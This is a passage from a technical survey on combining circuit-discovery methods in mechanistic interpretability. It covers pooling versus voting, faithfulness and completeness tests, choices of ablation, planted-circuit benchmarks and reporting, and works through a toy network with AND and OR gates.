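A strict cut-off in the first stage can remove heads that the circuit needs. When Gu and colleagues used EAP alone with a strict cut-off, it lost some of the S-inhibition heads, which are essential to the hand-found circuit but received low scores. With a generous cut-off, all four S-inhibition heads passed the first stage, and Edge Pruning then kept them. Gu and colleagues did not tune the cut-off, and they tested only one task and model.

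Mondorf and colleagues avoid a cut-off in the first stage by starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores (a warm start). Edges with high scores begin with a better chance of staying, but the search then adjusts every mask for 1,000 steps, so edges with low scores can still recover. The gain in average CPR over EAP-IG alone was 0.16 on the contest's private test set but only 0.06 on the public one. They do not report results for Edge Pruning without the warm start, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much of the gain came from the EAP-IG scores and how much from Edge Pruning itself.

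### What a filter loses for good

A second stage can remove false edges that the first let through, but it cannot restore real edges that the first removed. If the first stage keeps 90% of the real edges and the second finds 90% of those, the final circuit contains 81% of the real edges. Underestimating an edge's importance in the first stage is therefore worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can lose a real edge while an overestimate only adds some computing time.

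The loss can also be systematic. If plain EAP with noising filters the toy network, o1 and o2 both score zero and are removed. The second method then searches only the remaining edges, so it cannot find the OR gate even if it uses denoising. Keeping more edges will not reliably help, because edges that score zero rank last.

Removing only one edge of the gate would distort the result in another way. Suppose the filter removes o1 and the second search holds it at its corrupted value. Noising o2 then turns the gate off, so o2 looks necessary, although o1 could replace it in the full model.

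A safer filter keeps an edge that scores highly in either direction of patching, or uses EAP-IG, which gives some credit to the edges of both kinds of gate. Researchers can check the filter by running the slow method on a random sample of the discarded edges, with the rest of the model intact. A vote table should mark the edges that the filter removed with a "?" in the second method's column. Two searches that start from the same EAP filter belong to the same method family, because both miss the edges it removed.

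### Pool or vote

Whether to pool depends mainly on why the results differ. Pooling works if the measurements concern the same mechanism, their errors are at least partly independent, and the original measurements are available on a common scale. The following rule is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Reason for the difference | What to do |
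|---|---|
| Different samples of the same kind of prompt | Pool the prompts and search once, then resample to measure stability |
| Noising and denoising on the same prompts | Pool them in a joint search, but save the score for each direction |
| A known flaw in one set of prompts | Remove that evidence, then pool the rest |
| Prompts that use different mechanisms | Report separate circuits, without pooling or voting across them |
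| Scores that have no common scale, or circuits published without scores | Vote |

When the reason is unknown, it is better to run the searches separately first. Researchers can pool saved scores later, but they can't recover the separate scores from a pooled one. With the separate scores, they can also distinguish an edge that every method scored just below its cut-off from one that every method scored at zero, whereas a vote table records both as 0s.

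## Testing and reporting the combined claim

A combined circuit is a new hypothesis, since no method proposed it. Even if every method in a vote returns a working circuit, the vote can produce a set of edges that computes nothing. Researchers should test the combination on prompts that weren't used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 70% of their prompts to search for circuits, 15% to choose the threshold and 15% for the final test. For a combined circuit, following up single-method findings counts as part of the search. If someone repairs a circuit that failed the test, the new version needs new prompts too.

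The tests run from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Does every edge lie on a path from the input to the output?
2. Is the circuit faithful when it runs alone?
3. Do the circuit and the model still match after the same parts are missing from both?
4. Does the circuit beat each of the input circuits, and random circuits of the same size?

### Connection and faithfulness

A program can check the paths for gaps without running the model. Passing this check is weak evidence that the circuit works, because an AND gate with only one of its inputs is connected but never turns on. Nikankin and colleagues used exact optimisation to find the connected circuit with the highest total edge score. The resulting circuits had higher total scores than those chosen greedily, but were hardly more faithful.

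A faithfulness score should come with its spread across prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the hand-made IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few, it recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, which can happen when the model's own difference is close to zero. Averaging the per-prompt percentages also gave a much higher score than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's.

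### Completeness

M2's circuit in the toy network contains the edges a1, a2, o2, d1 and d2. Run alone, it outputs 2, the same as the full model. If a researcher removes o2 from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's output falls to 1, because nothing else in it feeds B2. The full model's output stays at 2, because o1 still activates the OR gate. This gap of 1 shows that M2's circuit is missing an edge. The circuit with all six true edges also outputs 2 when o2 is removed.

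The test that Chen, Yang and colleagues use takes less compute but would not detect M2's omission. Removing M2's whole circuit also removes d1 and d2, so the output is 0 whether or not o1 still works.

Miller and colleagues list four ways to test a whole circuit, which differ in the prompt used and in whether the researcher patches the circuit or everything outside it. The table shows these tests applied to the strict consensus (d1 and d2), M2's circuit and the six true edges.

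| Prompt | Patch | Output expected | d1 and d2 | M2's circuit | Six true edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Patching the circuit itself overwrites d1 and d2, the last edges before the output, so any circuit that contains those two edges passes. Patching everything outside the circuit is more informative. The strict consensus fails this test on the clean prompt, and using the corrupted prompt also reveals M2's missing edge. This last test needs one intervention per prompt, whereas a full check of completeness needs one for every possible set of removed parts.

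### Input circuits and random circuits

Combining the toy circuits did not improve faithfulness, because M2 and M3 already output 2, but it did improve completeness. M2 has a gap of 1 when o2 is missing, and M3 has the same gap when o1 is missing. The six-edge combined circuit has no gap for any set of removed edges. If a combined circuit does not beat its best input circuit on either measure, the researcher should report the input circuit instead. Larger circuits also have an advantage in this comparison, so each method should also be run at the combined circuit's size.

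Random circuits can be too weak a baseline, because edges drawn at random rarely join up into paths. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built stronger baselines by adding random paths from the input to the output until the random circuit reached the required size.

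Tests that remove a circuit also need matched controls. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with random components of the same number and type, so that a circuit full of MLP blocks did not look important just because MLP blocks are large. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the 20 top-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model tested, while removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. The researchers then deleted the circuit and searched again for a backup.

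An empty circuit is another useful baseline. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches simulated nervous systems for small working circuits, which must include certain interface neurons. In one simulation, those neurons alone reproduced most of the response, so almost any circuit would have passed. The search did no better there than random removal.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Edge-level evaluation keeps clean activations only on the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps them on all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Keeping those extra edges raised the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' shared edges by up to 85 percentage points.

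Combined circuits are especially prone to this problem. A vote can keep two components but drop the edge between them, and source-level evaluation may then restore it unnoticed.

Testing a circuit by whole components can lower its score. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit by its edges but tested it by whole heads. When Miller and colleagues tested it by edges, it recovered more of the logit difference, with a median well above 100% in one setting, possibly because whole heads include connections that work against the right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the units that define it, so a claim about edges needs an edge-level test.

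### The choice of ablation

Ablation means replacing the activations outside the circuit, which researchers can do in many ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The IOI circuit originally recovered 87% of the logit difference, but other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. For instance, replacing activations with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with average activations.

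There may be no correct way to ablate an edge when testing a circuit. For example, one small model computes what share of the letters so far are x, and one of its edges carries only the positions of the letters. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes the positions, so under that test the edge is part of the circuit. Whether the circuit should include the edge depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

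Later work has found the same sensitivity in larger models. In the three largest models studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the edges shared by all circuits partly worked when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but kept almost no accuracy when the replacements were average activations.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored circuits on 100 prompts by KL divergence from the full model. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the model's own answer (or, on the Greater-Than task, a correct one). In 13–24% of pairs found by the same method on four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better score did worse on the second set.

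Most of these errors were small. The average loss was one or two percentage points, or about one or two prompts in 100, so sampling noise could explain some of the errors. Much larger reversals appeared when the researchers changed the ablation. Among edited versions of a known Greater-Than circuit, scores from zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points. However, the researchers always judged which circuit was worse by substituting activations from other prompts, so the result shows that the two ablations disagree but not which is right.

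Using several metrics helps only a little. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the worse circuit a better score in 8.5% of Geng and colleagues' comparisons on the four tasks. Researchers should test a combined circuit with at least two ablations and treat a small difference in score as a tie.

A metric also favours any method that optimises it. ACDC and Edge Pruning select circuits for low KL divergence from the full model, so judging by KL divergence favours them over EAP scores based on logit difference. For a combined circuit, the fairest metric is one that none of the methods optimised, chosen before anyone sees the results. Seth and colleagues built six diagnostics into their toolkit because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

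### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues turned the usual requirements into statistical tests with stated error rates. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
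- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied these to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
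| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were still each more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because both tests assume that the circuit is good and reject it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. The equivalence test also does not measure how large the differences are, so a circuit that does far better than the model on half of the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass.

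Minimality conflicts with completeness wherever a model has redundant parts. In the six-edge toy circuit, removing either o1 or o2 alone changes nothing, so both would count as unnecessary under the test. This may be partly why the IOI circuit failed, since it includes the backup name movers. The test would also reject the false edge s, in this case correctly. Removing edges in pairs, as in the follow-up of single-method findings, distinguishes the redundant edges from the false one.

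*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error, in which two components of a circuit cancel each other out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so both look essential, but removing both leaves it working. The paper therefore distinguishes four grades of minimality. The weakest requires only that at least one part be essential, and the strongest requires the smallest possible faithful circuit.

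Hadad and colleagues also use proofs instead of sampled prompts. They join the model to a copy of the circuit and use a verification program to bound how far the two outputs can differ over a continuous range of inputs or replacement activations. Circuits that had passed sampling-based tests failed when the input changed slightly. The guarantee is much stronger than any test on a list of prompts can provide, but they demonstrated it only on vision models.

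### Models with a planted circuit

Testing a combining rule on a model with a known circuit shows directly whether the rule keeps the right edges. Tracr models have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 trained models that are more realistic, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

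Their training has two main components. They swap an activation in the known circuit with its value on another input, make the same swap in the matching part of the new model, and train the model to give the same output as the circuit. They also swap activations in parts of the model that match nothing in the circuit and penalise any change in the output. Without this penalty, the supposedly unused parts can end up affecting the output.

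Someone could run several discovery methods on these models, combine the results by each rule and count the errors. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The main objection to testing against planted circuits is that it assumes only one circuit is correct. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG on ten InterpBench models and compared its circuits with planted ones of the same size. On average, the EAP-IG circuits matched the model's answers more often than the planted circuit did in nine models and equally often in the tenth. This may be because InterpBench specifies components, not edges. Geng and colleagues converted the planted circuits by keeping every outgoing edge of each component. Some of those edges may do nothing, so a different circuit with the same number of edges could include more useful ones.

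The correct circuit against which discovery methods are scored also depends on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues scored methods against the edges that two Tracr models need when the rest are set to zero, but the methods themselves replaced activations with ones from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the methods, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

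A fairer benchmark would include deliberate redundancy and label it in the answer key. For an OR gate, a circuit containing either input could count as faithful, but it would need both to count as complete.

### Specificity

A circuit can pass all these tests and still not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks had this problem, while their neuron circuits were much more specific. Circuits found with RelP showed the same pattern. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, and by 26.8 points more when they consisted of neurons.

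Combining methods may make circuits even less specific, because every method is likely to select the components that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing the components that two tasks shared usually did more damage than removing those found in only one. Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

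If the selected components have low specificity, the selection can still be correct, but "the circuit for IOI" is the wrong name for them. Researchers can check specificity by running the same vote on an unrelated task and removing each combined circuit in turn.

Researchers should also test the circuit on variants of its task. Rai and colleagues studied questions about which object is in which box. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

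### A model report

A reader should be able to recompute the combined circuit from the report. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues stores each circuit in a file with its task, model, search method, units, scores and settings. For any claim that a circuit is sufficient, *ApproxBrain* recommends also reporting the baseline, the tolerance and how much searching was done. The example below adds the information needed to report a combination of methods. Its rule simplifies the tiers proposed earlier, and a researcher can apply it before knowing which kind of gate an edge feeds.

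| Item | Entry for the toy network |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Output of 2 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones |
| Units and ablation | Edges between components; corrupted activations, which are all 0 here |
| Methods and families | Noising: M1 (gradient), M2 (greedy), M3 (learned mask). Denoising: M4 (gradient). M1 and M3 share a set of prompts |
| Votes | d1, d2: all four. a1, a2: M1, M2, M3. o1: M3, M4. o2: M2, M4. s: M1, M3 |
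| Rule, fixed in advance | An edge is in the core if at least half of the methods select it, including both patching directions. Any other edge with a vote is contested and needs follow-up on fresh prompts |
| Core | d1, d2, o1, o2; output alone 1 |
| Contested and accepted | a1, a2. Restoring either alone does nothing, but restoring both raises the output from 0 to 1, as expected for an AND gate |
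| Contested and rejected | s. It has no effect alone or in pairs, and the noising methods do not select it on sound prompts |
| Tests of the six-edge circuit | Connected; output alone 2; no gap after any removal |
| Comparisons | M2 and M3 also output 2, but each has a gap of 1 after one removal. Of the seven possible circuits with six edges, three output 2, and only this one has no gaps |
| Not examined | Other tasks, so specificity is unknown; other ablations; the inside of each component |

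For a real model, the last row would be much longer. It would list the components that some methods could not score, the contested edges that nobody had time to follow up, and the task variants that nobody tried.

The report should also state the claim in words, so that a later experiment can contradict it. For the toy network, the claim is that the output is the sum of B1, which needs both A1 and A2, and B2, which needs either A3 or A4.
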